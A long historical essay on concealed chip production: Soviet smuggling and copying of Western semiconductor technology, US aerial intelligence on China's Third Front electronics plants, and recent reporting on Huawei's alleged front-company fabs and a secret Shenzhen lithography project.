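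The commission's shopping list included a memory tester from the American chip company Fairchild. The Soviet electronics ministry wanted a sample and its manuals so that engineers could copy the tester, and it hoped to buy more for its production lines. Soviet agents obtained one, and copying its design saved several hundred man-years of work. Between 1976 and 1980, the electronics industry received more than 6,000 pieces of hardware through this programme.

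The bulk buyers obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. In one early year they illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating wafers, ten machines for aligning patterns and three chip testers. The next year they got another 24 crystal growers and 64 furnaces, as well as machines for making the patterns. The purchases covered every stage of production, and the Pentagon thought some single deals might have supplied complete lines.

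Private traders did most of the work. A trader agreed a price with Soviet officials, often in Moscow, where Western police could not watch. He then ordered the equipment through a dummy firm, named a false customer on the export licence and shipped the goods through a third country. The Soviet side paid by letter of credit. Some traders also installed and serviced the machines. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part.

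Richard Mueller, a West German, once had more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. His dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

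Traders supplied finished chips as well, perhaps as many as 100 million a year to the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. That is more than the CIA's estimate of all Soviet chip production in 1972. The 100 million figure is an upper guess, but even a fraction of it would mean the Soviet Union depended on foreign chips while building an industry to replace them.

The Pentagon credited the imported equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. Zelenograd's veterans say the Soviet lag was small until about 1980 and then grew. Both had reasons to choose their figures, since the Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls and the veterans were defending their life's work. They may also have measured different things. Imported machines could have improved Soviet mass production from a very low level while new designs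 fell further behind.

### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", gave the West much of its evidence of the collection effort. An engineer, he evaluated the stolen material for Directorate T, the KGB's science and technology branch. The 4,000 KGB documents he photographed for the French named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, in ten KGB stations in the West. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in the summer of 1981.

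Weiss, who read the documents, writes that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements. The Pentagon gives a success rate of about one-third a year for the Military Industrial Commission's whole programme. The figures may differ because Weiss was describing only the KGB, and because requests that failed one year could succeed later.

The Soviets collected some foreign technology legally. A group of senior Soviet computer and electronics managers once obtained visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company in Mineola, Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, too late for the Defense Department to object.

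In January 1982 Weiss proposed that the CIA supply Line X with the products it was seeking, altered to pass inspection and fail later. He writes that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and that the Soviet side never detected the operation. Weiss had a stake in the story, and he does not identify a chip or a weapon that failed. Even so, relying on smuggled chips carried a real risk of sabotage, because a buyer who depends on smugglers cannot ask the manufacturer whether a part is genuine.

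The CIA also warned allied governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. According to Weiss, this destroyed Line X in Europe. Soviet investigators discovered Vetrov's spying after arresting him for killing a fellow KGB officer, and the state executed him in 1983.

### Copying American designs

Soviet engineers based many of their chips on American ones. The KR580IK80A microprocessor was a version of Intel's 8080A, and its part number resembled the original's. The Pentagon also says that Soviet factories directly copied a family of Texas Instruments logic chips, and that the copies went into missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s.

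Calling Soviet chips "copies" can be misleading. A chip's layout does not reveal the temperatures, gases and treatments that made the original work, so Soviet engineers had to adapt each copied design to their own processes. Malashevich and Malashevich say that exact copies were impossible for this reason, and the CIA agreed that Soviet microprocessors were adaptations. Some designs were original, and an American firm that examined a K587 microprocessor in 1978 found evidence that Soviet engineers could design their own.

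Copying guaranteed a delay because engineers could not start until the original chip was on sale. The CIA estimated that adapting an American chip and getting it into pilot production took at least three years. The Soviet microprocessors its analysts could date appeared four to seven years after their American counterparts. Angstrem's early memory chips seem to have followed the originals sooner, which suggests either that simple chips took less time or that the Russian dates refer to very small batches.

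Copying became harder as chips grew more complex. By 1985 a team copying an advanced chip had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and work out how they fitted together before it could start on the manufacturing process. The 256K memory chip shows how badly this work could go, although it was not an exact equivalent of the standard Western part. Work on it began in Zelenograd in 1985, and for three years Angstrem made only a few, which it marked as an experimental batch. CPU Shack calls the yield "depressingly low".

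At an East German exhibition in Moscow in the autumn of 1988, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, gave Mikhail Gorbachev a one-megabit memory chip. At about that time the Soviet side decided to put East German silicon into its own 256K chips, which had a quarter of that capacity. Later it used silicon bought on the open market. A Soviet part number was therefore not always evidence that a Soviet plant had made the silicon inside.

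### Why the gap widened after 1980

The Russian and American accounts list much the same causes: secrecy between institutes, copying, isolation from foreign suppliers, weak civilian demand and central planning. All five were already present in the 1960s, when, by Brykin's account, the industry cut its lag in various fields to between two and five years. They therefore cannot explain a decline from around 1980 unless they became more harmful.

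Each new generation of chips needed purer materials and more precise machines, but in 1978 the leadership refused to fund re-equipment. The loss of the KGB's network came too late to have started the decline, though it probably made catching up harder.

A Japanese company built a complete memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, and handed it over in December 1976. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stored bits in a magnetic film on wires. Its rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. New factories often start slowly, and this one did not make chips. Still, its output suggests that buying or stealing machines could not have been enough while local suppliers provided bad materials.

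Central planning made those suppliers hard to improve. Soviet managers earned bonuses by meeting output quotas, so they had little reason to change a process or listen to customers. Brykin writes that other industries refused to make materials and machines of the purity and precision that electronics needed. Other planned economies sometimes did better. The Wuxi factory in China ran a complete Toshiba line for television chips, and East Germany, which was also under the embargo, made the 256K silicon that Angstrem could not. Planning alone therefore did not make volume production impossible, though neither case shows what the chips cost.

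Weak civilian demand lowered yields. American manufacturers told analysts that they owed much of their high yield to making chips in very large numbers, which quickly revealed the steps that ruined the most chips. They sold most of their output to civilian customers and picked out the best for the armed forces. Soviet plants made small runs for the military and then moved on to the next type, often before they had the process under control. The 1,020 designs of 1975 may therefore have been as much a weakness as an achievement.

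It is difficult to say how much of the lag this caused, because low yields also kept chips from civilians who wanted them. In the first three and a half years of the 1986–90 plan, three of the ministries responsible made 291,300 personal computers, only 26 per cent of the planned number, even though the state had by then decided that it wanted civilian computers.

If the CIA's minimum is right, copying accounts for a delay of about three years. The other one to three years of the lag in microprocessors that the agency estimated in 1985 must have other causes, as must the poor yields. Copying was also partly a result of slow development. Brykin says that weapon designers asked for new components sooner than the institutes could develop them, so the institutes turned to foreign models.

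Secrecy is the hardest cause to isolate. Brykin lists the "strictest" secrecy among the tasks that the 1962 decree set for Zelenograd, and says that its planners followed the principles of Arzamas-16. In 1985 the CIA reported that an "extraordinary compartmentalization of information" led institutes to duplicate each other's work unknowingly. Neither gives an example from a chip plant or estimates the time lost.

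Ministries had reasons besides secrecy not to cooperate. Thirty of them were involved in making personal computers, each with its own plan to meet. Two institutes could have duplicated work because it was classified or because their ministries had no reason to talk. Zelenograd's specialists could easily consult each other, yet the centre still fell behind. Secrecy probably did more damage between Zelenograd and the distant serial-production plants, because engineers at both ends needed to exchange detailed process knowledge.

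The best-supported explanations for the Soviet lag in chips are poor materials and small production runs, which both kept yields low, and the missed investment of the late 1970s. Secrecy probably made all three worse, but nobody has shown that an open Soviet chip industry would have kept up.

### The plants after 1991

The ministry disappeared with the Soviet Union, and its plants lost most of their protected market to foreign chips. Integral survived in independent Belarus. In Zelenograd, Angstrem was reportedly bankrupt by 2022, and there were legal claims over missing equipment at its offshoot Angstrem-T, according to an Asia Times article that year by Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official who had worked on export controls.

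Mikron was still trying to develop processes that Bryen judged to be 20 to 30 years old, and it needed investment and new equipment to do so. Russian weapons destroyed in Ukraine contained many American, European and Asian chips. Bryen attributes Russia's weakness in chipmaking largely to the export controls of the 1980s, which he had helped to run, but Zelenograd was struggling to turn designs into working chips well before then.

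## What Western intelligence could and could not see

American analysts could judge the Soviet chip industry partly by examining chips they had obtained. For the new factories in China's interior, they relied much more on aerial photographs. *Chinese Industry from the Air* (Tomlinson 1967), an article in a classified CIA journal, explained how much an economist could learn from those photographs. It appeared three years after the Third Front began.

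By then China was very hard to study from outside. In 1961, after the Great Leap Forward collapsed, Chinese newspapers stopped printing meaningful industrial figures, and the government limited most foreign visitors to set tours. It also refused to let foreign technicians install the plants it bought abroad, or even to tell the suppliers where the equipment was going, even though this often meant losing the suppliers' guarantees.

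The best new source was the U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane that pilots from Taiwan flew over the mainland. Tomlinson thought its photographs were about as valuable for studying China as the official statistical yearbook was for studying Soviet industry. For older plants, analysts could also use Japanese and Nationalist records and the fairly reliable reports that the Communists published until 1959. The Third Front began after those reports stopped, so analysts had no published history of its new plants to compare with the photographs.

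### Recognising a factory from the air

Some plants were immediately recognisable from the air. A steelworks has blast furnaces and coke ovens, an oil refinery has rows of storage tanks, and a modern aluminium plant has long halls beside a large transformer station. A trained interpreter had to study copper refineries, most chemical plants and some cement works carefully to identify them. A few industries were impossible to identify from the air. Tomlinson gives the example of titanium. Two of the leading American titanium plants occupied old steelworks whose exteriors had not changed, so an interpreter would probably have called them steel mills.

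On a clear U-2 photograph, interpreters could measure the side of a building to within 5 feet and its height to within 10 feet. This was enough to estimate aluminium capacity, because a plant could make about one ton a year for every square yard of floor in its electrolysis halls. The halls at Fushun covered about 80,000 square yards, so the plant's estimated capacity was 80,000 tons a year. The smallest halls were typically 75 feet wide and 450 feet long, so an error of 5 feet in both length and width would change their area by only about 8 per cent.

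Actual output was harder to estimate. Smoke and steam usually showed only that a plant was running. The number of railway wagons was a better guide to how busy it was, while heaps of raw material were often misleading. Tomlinson thought his estimates of electricity output were good only to an order of magnitude. Plants with large furnaces were easier to follow because their operators rarely shut them down. If such a plant was running in two photographs taken months apart, it had probably run in between.

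New construction was easy to watch. Photo interpreters could see builders clear the ground, lay access roads or railway spurs, put up security fences and finish the offices. They could also follow the building of new railways through remote regions, from the first earthworks to the track. Changes inside an existing building left few traces, apart from materials or equipment lying outside.

Even to assess a steelworks, analysts needed collateral information, meaning intelligence from sources other than photographs. Tomlinson estimated that the Wuhan works made about two million tons of pig iron in 1966. He knew the capacity of its three blast furnaces from other sources and used the photographs to judge that they had been busy all year. Interpreters also combined written descriptions with photographs to locate eight possible arms factories at Kunming, in the southwest, according to the CIA's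 *K'un-ming Arsenal Complex*.

### Where an electronics plant would fall

Tomlinson does not discuss electronics, but by his criteria a plant that made transistors or simple chips would probably belong in the same category as a titanium plant. It had no blast furnace or row of kilns, needed few railway wagons because its products fitted into boxes, and in the 1960s could occupy ordinary workshops. One semiconductor factory in central Beijing, where 60 housewives worked, was in a former chimney workshop, and no photograph could have shown its new use.

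A guarded perimeter could show that a site was important without showing what it made. The CIA's *Secured Installations, Chiu-Chieng, China* responds to a request for the function and size of three partly secured sites still under construction. The interpreter gave their basic function as "manufacturing".

Capacity would have been even harder to judge. An aluminium hall of a given size makes a fairly predictable tonnage, but two chip plants of the same size can differ tenfold in their output of working chips because their yields differ. Interpreters could not have told which plant made more by measuring the buildings.

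Radar factories were easier to recognize because a finished radar is large and engineers have to test it in the open. An electronics plant was therefore most likely to escape recognition if it made small parts, and it would have been safest inside a building that analysts had already identified as something else. The Third Front's planners instead built on empty hillsides, where the new roads, terraces and blocks of flats would have attracted photo interpreters' attention long before production began.

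### Jinkouhe under the clouds

A new site was easy to watch only when the weather allowed. The Third Front built a gaseous diffusion plant at Jinkouhe, in a gorge in Sichuan, to enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of membranes. Such a plant needs very large halls and a lot of electricity, so it should be among the easier secret factories to recognise.

Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* uses all the available declassified images from Corona, the first American spy satellites, to reconstruct what American analysts saw. The last good picture before 1974 dated from August 1968. It showed a finished electrical substation, many finished support buildings, and the foundations of the two diffusion halls taking shape. Quite a few further attempts to photograph the plant between 1969 and 1971 failed because clouds covered the gorge.

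In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, reported that the plant was under construction and would probably be fully operational by late 1974. The National Intelligence Estimate of 1974, a joint judgement by the American agencies, moved the date to 1975. According to Chinese official histories and a scientific paper on the workers' radiation exposure, the plant had started up in 1970.

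Part of the gap may come from a difference in definition, because a plant can run for years before it is fully operational. But the 1974 estimate still described construction as "proceeding", and nothing in it suggests that analysts knew the plant was already enriching uranium. They knew where the plant was and what it was for, but they had its status wrong by about four years. A calculation of China's stock of enriched uranium based on their dates would have left out everything the plant produced in that time.

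Analysts could also misread clear photographs. Early on, they mismeasured the main hall of China's first diffusion plant, at Lanzhou, and Arms Control Wonk reports that the mistake left estimates of the plant's capacity uncertain for decades.

### Electronics plants in the provincial surveys

The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which analysed these pictures for the American government, compiled surveys of whole Chinese provinces. The surveys show how the Third Front looked to analysts who had good photographs but little other information.

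NPIC's *Developments in Hupeh Province, China* (1973) covers Hubei, using pictures from the last three months of 1972. Ninety per cent of the province was free of cloud in at least some of them. The report lists 43 new or expanding industrial sites, six of which the interpreters had not seen before. It notes that many of the plants were spread through connected mountain valleys, which gave them "natural concealment and protection", and that the same pattern appeared in other parts of China. The interpreters had in effect worked out the Third Front's siting rule from these pictures, several years before the programme's name appeared in the *People's Daily*.

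New railways helped imagery interpreters find factories in remote valleys. The factories needed transport, so an interpreter who followed the track would eventually reach one. The survey closely links railway building in Hubei with industrial expansion along the new lines.

Interpreters could find a plant without knowing what it made. The largest site in the survey covered about 150 square kilometres and had more than 140 large buildings, but NPIC listed it as the "Shih-yen-chen Unidentified Industrial Complex". Its size and its location at Shiyan fit the No. 2 Auto Works, a truck manufacturer and one of China's biggest factories.

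The survey's electronics section lists two radar factories but no component plants. At Shashi, on the Yangtze, interpreters could name the product because three finished radars and the chassis of a fourth were visible. Plants that made smaller things appear in the industrial section under vague labels such as "fabrication plant" or "light industry". Of the 43 sites in that section, 29 have labels that do not name a product.

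Factory 4504, the machinery plant in Nanzhang county, may be one of three plants that NPIC lists under "Nan-chang", an older spelling of the county's name. Two of the three were south of the county seat, at roughly the right distance to be Factory 4504. NPIC labeled one a "fabrication plant" and the other "probable heavy" fabrication. A reader in Washington could not have learned from either label that the plant served the electronics industry.

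NPIC's survey of Gansu, *Kansu Province China* (1974), is more relevant to chips because the state had set up the Yonghong integrated circuit factory in the province's Qin'an county. The survey lists 63 "electronics" sites, but these were radar stations, radio stations and a spacecraft tracking facility. Factories are in a separate list of 90 industrial sites, which includes a "Chin-an Fabrication Complex N" and a "Chin-an Fabrication Complex S" whose coordinates are a few kilometres north and south of the county town of Qin'an.

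One of these complexes may well have included Yonghong. The name and position fit, though there could have been other factories in the same valley. If the match is right, American interpreters recorded the exact location of a chip plant within about four years of its founding without knowing that it made chips.

The Gansu survey lists only three facilities as unidentified. All three were underground, one at a missile test centre and two near Lanzhou. The interpreters knew less than this low number suggests, because another 46 of the province's 90 industrial sites were listed under "general fabrication and manufacturing" or "general industry". A few of these had more specific names, such as a vehicle repair works, but most had been identified only as factories.

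The interpreters occasionally knew much more. They called one Gansu site "Explosives Plant 805", using the code number meant to keep the plant secret, and listed the four explosives it made. They are very unlikely to have got the number from a high-altitude photograph, so they must have had another source.

### The tunnels near Zunyi

American interpreters were also studying Guizhou. NPIC's *Storage Complex Kuei-yang, China* (May 1966), a set of briefing notes on a depot at Guiyang, records 126 cargo trucks and a railway spur under construction. That same year, the first workers arrived at the Yongguang semiconductor plant in the mountains further east. Photographs detailed enough to count trucks would also have shown a new factory and its housing, if a camera had passed over the right valley on a clear day.

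A radar factory near Zunyi, in northern Guizhou, shows how much photo interpreters could learn about a concealed electronics plant. NPIC's *Duanzeguo (Tuan-tse-kou) Radar Production Plant* (1980) describes two manufacturing areas connected by tunnels, with housing, a fuel store and an area for testing radars. Interpreters first noticed the plant late in its construction, so they missed the early building work that Tomlinson considered easy to follow. Most of the plant looked complete from outside by March 1974.

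The analysts first saw a probable missile guidance radar in the test area in August 1977. By August 1979 there were five radar bases at the plant, which convinced them that series production had begun. They thought the plant could make 10 to 12 radars a year.

This was a good estimate of output for a factory with tunnels in a remote valley, but it depended on the radars standing outdoors. In one of the two manufacturing areas, the interpreters saw workshops, a laboratory and a place for treating liquid waste, but never a radar or other electronic equipment. If the plant had made only components, all of it would have looked like that, and the analysts would have had no product to count.

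The 1980 report also cites a July 1975 study called "Tsun-i Strategic Industrial Complex" (Tsun-i is Zunyi), so American analysts had grouped factories in this part of Guizhou into a single complex while the Third Front was still under way. They had probably photographed at least one of Base 083's factories, but they may have listed the factories only as "fabrication plants". To learn that the plants made electronics, they would have needed collateral information, perhaps the Japanese report that one retired worker remembered.

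### Seventy computers a year

Analysts could also study the industry through its products. In June 1965, as the first Third Front projects were starting, the Scientific Intelligence Committee, a joint committee of the American agencies, reviewed Chinese research and industry. Its *Science and Technology in Communist China Through 1970* (1965) reports that China was making more than 70 types of germanium transistor and at least 20 types of diode. The committee thought China was well behind in refining germanium and silicon on an industrial scale and short of test equipment, but expected it to have suitable materials for almost all military uses by 1970.

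Seven years later the CIA's *China* (1972), a memorandum on the country's computer industry, estimated that Chinese factories would build no more than 70 computers that year. About 50 would be digital and the rest analogue machines, which represent numbers as voltages. The Soviet Union had made more than 1,000 computers in 1971 and the United States more than 20,000. The analysts named seven plants:

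| Plant | Type of computer | Estimated yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Wire Communications Plant No. 738 | Digital | 20–30 |
| Beijing Radio Plant No. 3 | Digital | 5–10 |
| Shanghai Radio Plant No. 13 | Digital | Fewer than 10 |
| Tianjin Electronic Instruments Plant | Digital | 5–6 |
| Another Beijing radio plant | Analogue | – |
| Shanghai Electric Relay Plant | Analogue | – |
| Chongqing Geological Instruments Plant | Analogue, for seismic surveys | – |

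Chinese workers assembled computers by hand in batches of three to six, and machines of the same model differed slightly. Chinese institutes had built prototypes with integrated circuits, but the CIA believed that the country could make the chips only on a laboratory scale, mainly because of poor quality control. The chips in China's most advanced prototype, the model 111, had at most five transistors each. The computer used 15,000 of them, so building ten would have required 150,000 working chips.

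Six of the seven plants were in Beijing, Shanghai or Tianjin, and the seventh was in Chongqing, in the interior. The memorandum lists factories that built computers, not those that supplied the parts, so it would have left out Third Front chip plants such as Yongguang and Yonghong even if the CIA had known about them.

The text the CIA has released does not mention the missile computer institute near Xi'an, later the 771 Institute. This omission is more telling because the memorandum includes workshops at research institutes and a university that had made only prototypes, and the analysts thought the strategic weapons programme was China's most urgent reason to build better computers. They may have left missile computers to colleagues who studied weapons, or a censor may have removed the passage. Otherwise, they missed one of the few places in the interior where electronics engineers were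 doing important work.

Wang Shouwu's figures for national chip output in 1977 were very low. They probably included the military plants, and if so, the hidden plants in the mountains cannot have made many chips. The CIA was broadly right about the size of the industry, because the plants it had missed made so little.

Some of the memorandum's evidence came from machines that China had chosen to display, such as a prototype with integrated circuits that Plant No. 738 had recently exhibited. Foreigners also visited city factories. A contributor to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, who made about 20 trips to China from 1965 onwards, watched workers in Shanghai assembling transistors on Chinese-made machines in 1980. Analysts could easily learn about plants that received such visitors or exhibited their products. A small institute that made computers only for missiles did neither, and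 the computers it delivered could matter a great deal to an enemy but were too few to change any estimate of national production.

### Learning about Zelenograd

Western analysts knew about Zelenograd because the Soviet press wrote about the town and praised its architecture. It was harder to find out what its institutes could make. By Tomlinson's criteria, a photograph of its laboratories, pilot plants and blocks of flats would have revealed little about chips. Most of the useful evidence came from products, publications and people.

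Chips were the most reliable source on Soviet designs, but they revealed little about yield or output. The same was true of the samples that Valiev showed to Motorola.

Western readers could learn from publications what a machine did without learning who had made it. The K-200, an industrial process-control computer from Filipp Staros's bureau in Leningrad, used what Kuchment calls the first Soviet-made integrated circuits and carried out 40,000 operations a second. American and British reviewers thought it well engineered but not innovative. They were right to take it seriously but had no way of knowing that its chief designer was an American.

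A few people in the West could have told intelligence agencies about Staros and Joel Barr. Morton Nadler, an American computer engineer, was working in Prague when the two men left for the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s. They asked him to join them in designing small computers for military and industrial use. He refused, but exchanged letters with Staros for a while. Staros boasted that he had first choice of the country's best graduates and was inventing an "eye in the sky", which Nadler took to mean a spy satellite. Nadler left Prague in 1959, three years before the Zelenograd decree. It is unclear whether any Western agency asked him what he knew.

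In 1976 an American computer expert on a scientific exchange met Barr, still posing as a South African, at a conference in Tashkent. The American later spent an evening at Barr's flat in Leningrad, where Barr said he had picked up his New York accent from American friends in Johannesburg, and asked about restricted technology. The visitor thought Barr's knowledge of American computing was at most two months out of date. The meeting provided good evidence of how closely Soviet engineers followed American work, but none of how many chips their factories could make.

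Émigrés knew much more about the organisation and the people in it. Kuchment began hearing about Staros and Barr from them in about 1982, a year before he identified Staros as Alfred Sarant. Eric Firdman, who had worked under Staros, hesitated over a photograph of Sarant until someone drew a small moustache on it. Western agencies had probably questioned some of these émigrés earlier. But émigrés could describe a workplace only after leaving it, often many years later. Those who spoke to Kuchment also knew Staros's Leningrad bureau better than the Zelenograd plants.

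Soviet efforts to obtain Western equipment were another clue, because a request for a chip tester showed that Soviet factories could not make a good enough one.

The CIA could form a fair idea from all this of which chips the Soviet Union could design and roughly how far behind it was. Its estimates of output were much worse, and the top of its tentative range for Soviet microprocessor production in 1983 was ten times the bottom. An agreement limiting the number of chips could not be enforced with an estimate that loose.

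### What the files leave out

The declassified record gives a distorted picture of how well Western intelligence did. Censors removed dates and whole passages from the Chinese surveys and the computer memorandum, and other files are still secret. The censors have probably been more careful to protect informants than old cameras. If so, the released papers exaggerate the part that photographs played. Allen Thomson, a reader commenting on Arms Control Wonk's article, wrote that about 99 per cent of what the United States knew about secret Soviet and Chinese matters came from photographs and intercepted electronic signals. Tomlinson, who had seen the classified material on Chinese industry, thought photographs alone were "only a minimal foundation" for an estimate.

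A more serious problem is that the known cases include only plants that an intelligence agency found or the government later admitted to, so they make concealment look harder than it may have been. Historians know that the Americans were wrong about Jinkouhe because Chinese writers later published its start-up date. If China had built another plant that no satellite photographed and no official history mentioned, neither side's published record would show it.

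Historians could partly correct for this. China has now named most of the factories in Base 083, and local histories describe where many of them stood. NPIC kept a central file of the sites its interpreters found, with coordinates. If the Guizhou entries were open, a researcher could check how many of the base's factories appear there, when interpreters first saw each one and what they called it. That would give a detection rate for one group of hidden electronics plants, but not for plants that China has never acknowledged.

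## Secret chip projects in China since 2022

Public knowledge of China's current chip projects comes from news reports, American government notices, company records and commercial satellite images. No archive has opened its files on them, and much of the information comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to the available sources, Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, has had fabs built under other companies' names, and engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen have built a machine for printing the most advanced chips. Some commentators also see the government's policy of building up a "strategic hinterland" as a return of the Third Front.

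Huawei and the laboratory had a reason for secrecy that the Third Front's planners did not. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant companies needed a licence to supply it with American goods. In 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China. The people running these projects therefore needed to mislead foreign suppliers and the officials who issue export licences. No agreement limits how many chips China may make, so they had no treaty inspectors to deceive.

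### Fabs under other companies' names

The first public sign came in December 2022, when the American government put PXW, a young chip company in Shenzhen, on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs the list, said PXW might pass goods on to an organisation already listed, which it did not name.

Eight months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group in Washington, warned that Huawei was assembling a secret set of fabs across China. Bloomberg first reported the warning, and Business Recorder (2023) summarized it. The association said that Huawei had bought at least two existing plants and was building three more, with an estimated 30 billion dollars from the state. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, Huawei had acquired plants from Fujian Jinhua and from Si'En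 in Qingdao, and was helping PXW and another Shenzhen company, Pensun, to build theirs. SwaySure, a state-backed memory company, would supply Huawei with chips.

The arrangement would let Huawei obtain American machines indirectly, because a supplier could ship them to SwaySure without the licence it would have needed for Huawei. Soviet buyers had used dummy firms for the same purpose, but those firms often did little except place orders. The companies around Huawei had real factories and engineers, which made them more convincing as customers but also much easier to find.

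The evidence linking these companies to Huawei is uneven. In October 2024 the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to act against what they called a "clandestine" network. They wrote that one investment group, owned by the city of Shenzhen, ultimately controlled PXW, SwaySure and a third company, Pengxinxu. They also wrote that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure and that journalists had visited the sites. A shared owner is weak evidence by itself, because a Chinese city may invest in several chip companies without handing them to Huawei. Some of the letter's other sources are weaker still. Its footnotes cite posts on Chinese question-and-answer and discussion sites to support SwaySure's connection with Huawei.

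In December 2024 the US government added Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Si'En to its Entity List, along with SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, and Yuliangsheng, which makes lithography machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) describes them as posing a "significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips in China. In *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*, Amir (2026) treats such listings as the closest thing to official confirmation that the companies form one network.

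The listings may not independently confirm the trade association's warning, because officials may have relied mainly on the association for evidence. While the listings were still under consideration, people familiar with the discussions said it was unclear whether the Commerce Department had any further evidence of the links to Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*. Most of the companies under consideration had already appeared in the association's presentation. The department can also list a company for what it might do in future, without proving that it has done anything.

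### Satellite pictures of Guanlan

In May 2025, the Financial Times published Planet Labs satellite images of three chip plants in Guanlan, on the edge of Shenzhen, where construction had begun in 2022. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper also visited the area, and people close to the manufacturers told it that Huawei ran one plant itself, while SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the other two.

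The pictures showed where the plants were and how fast they had grown, but the attribution to Huawei came from the unnamed people and the visits. American photo interpreters had a similar difficulty with the factories in Gansu. A newspaper can now use commercial satellites to find a plant and work out when it was built, but it still needs informants to learn who runs it.

Even the status of Huawei's plant was uncertain, because two summaries of the same Financial Times report differed. heise online said the plant had started up and was making 7-nanometre-class chips, the most advanced that Chinese factories then produced in quantity. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) said construction was nearly finished, but full operation was at least a year away because Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese equipment. Both could be right if the plant was making a few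 chips while engineers were still installing and adjusting most of its machines. American intelligence had trouble making the same distinction at the Jinkouhe uranium plant.

Huawei and the trade association did not immediately respond to Reuters in August 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Huawei has since denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, and by July 2026 it was also denying reports that it controlled at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts. Amir takes that number from press reports and analysts' posts. The association had counted five in 2023. The network may have grown since then, or analysts may have begun to include more of the companies around it.

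The same month, Li (2026) described, in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, a plan by Huawei, SwaySure and the government for another memory plant in Shenzhen that would use 12-inch wafers. This report was also unconfirmed, but it appeared before the plant was making anything.

### What the false ownership hid

The fabs' existence and location were hardly secret. PXW was on a US government list the year construction began at Guanlan, and anyone could buy a satellite image of the site. Outsiders also knew roughly what most of the companies intended to make. SiCarrier avoided attention for several years, then showed about 30 of its tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, three months after the US added it to the Entity List. By then it had less to lose from publicity and needed customers.

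Huawei is accused of hiding ownership, which does not fit neatly under existence, location, products or output. On the public record, the secret lasted a little over a year, from 2022 until the association's warning in August 2023. Industry knowledge exposed it first, followed by company records and reporters' visits. Huawei still denies the accusation, and a court might want better proof than anyone has published.

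Ownership would matter much less to an inspector counting chips than it does to an export official, who needs to know who will end up with a machine. PXW's plant belongs on an inspector's list whether the owner is Huawei, the city of Shenzhen or somebody else. Front companies would not hide a large building from satellites, but they could still complicate an agreement by obscuring who received the finished chips, or by letting a government blame a private firm for breaking the rules.

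Output remains the least known of the four. None of the reports gives a count of working chips from Guanlan. The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) puts Huawei's target for the year at 1.6 million dies, or individual pieces of silicon, for its Ascend line of AI chips. But that is a company target, and much of the production takes place at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so it does not show how many working chips any one fab made.

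These fabs are also a poor test of how well a state could hide a fab if it tried. Their builders put them in a suburb of one of China's biggest cities, near Huawei's headquarters, and disguised only the name on the order forms. That made them easier to detect than a plant designed to deceive inspectors would be.

### The Shenzhen prototype

A second, much better concealed project concerned lithography, the projection of circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength lets it print very fine lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It charges about 250 million dollars for each and says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

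In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of their own. Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) carries the full report. Its main sources are two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and others supported parts of the story. The Chinese government, Huawei and the institutes involved did not respond to questions, so almost everything known about the laboratory comes from a handful of anonymous people.

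They said the team included former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired and born in China. One engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with a generous signing bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases, and his managers told him to call them by their false names. A second person confirmed that the project issued such cards so that other workers there would not learn who the recruits were. The state had classified the work under national security, and outsiders were not even supposed to know that the engineers were there.

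Huawei helped coordinate the participating companies and institutes, which employed thousands of engineers. It kept its own teams apart, so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Staff on chip projects often slept at their workplace during the week, and the more sensitive teams had limited use of their phones. A separate group of about 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts of lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk. The filming recorded how the parts fitted together and would also have made theft harder.

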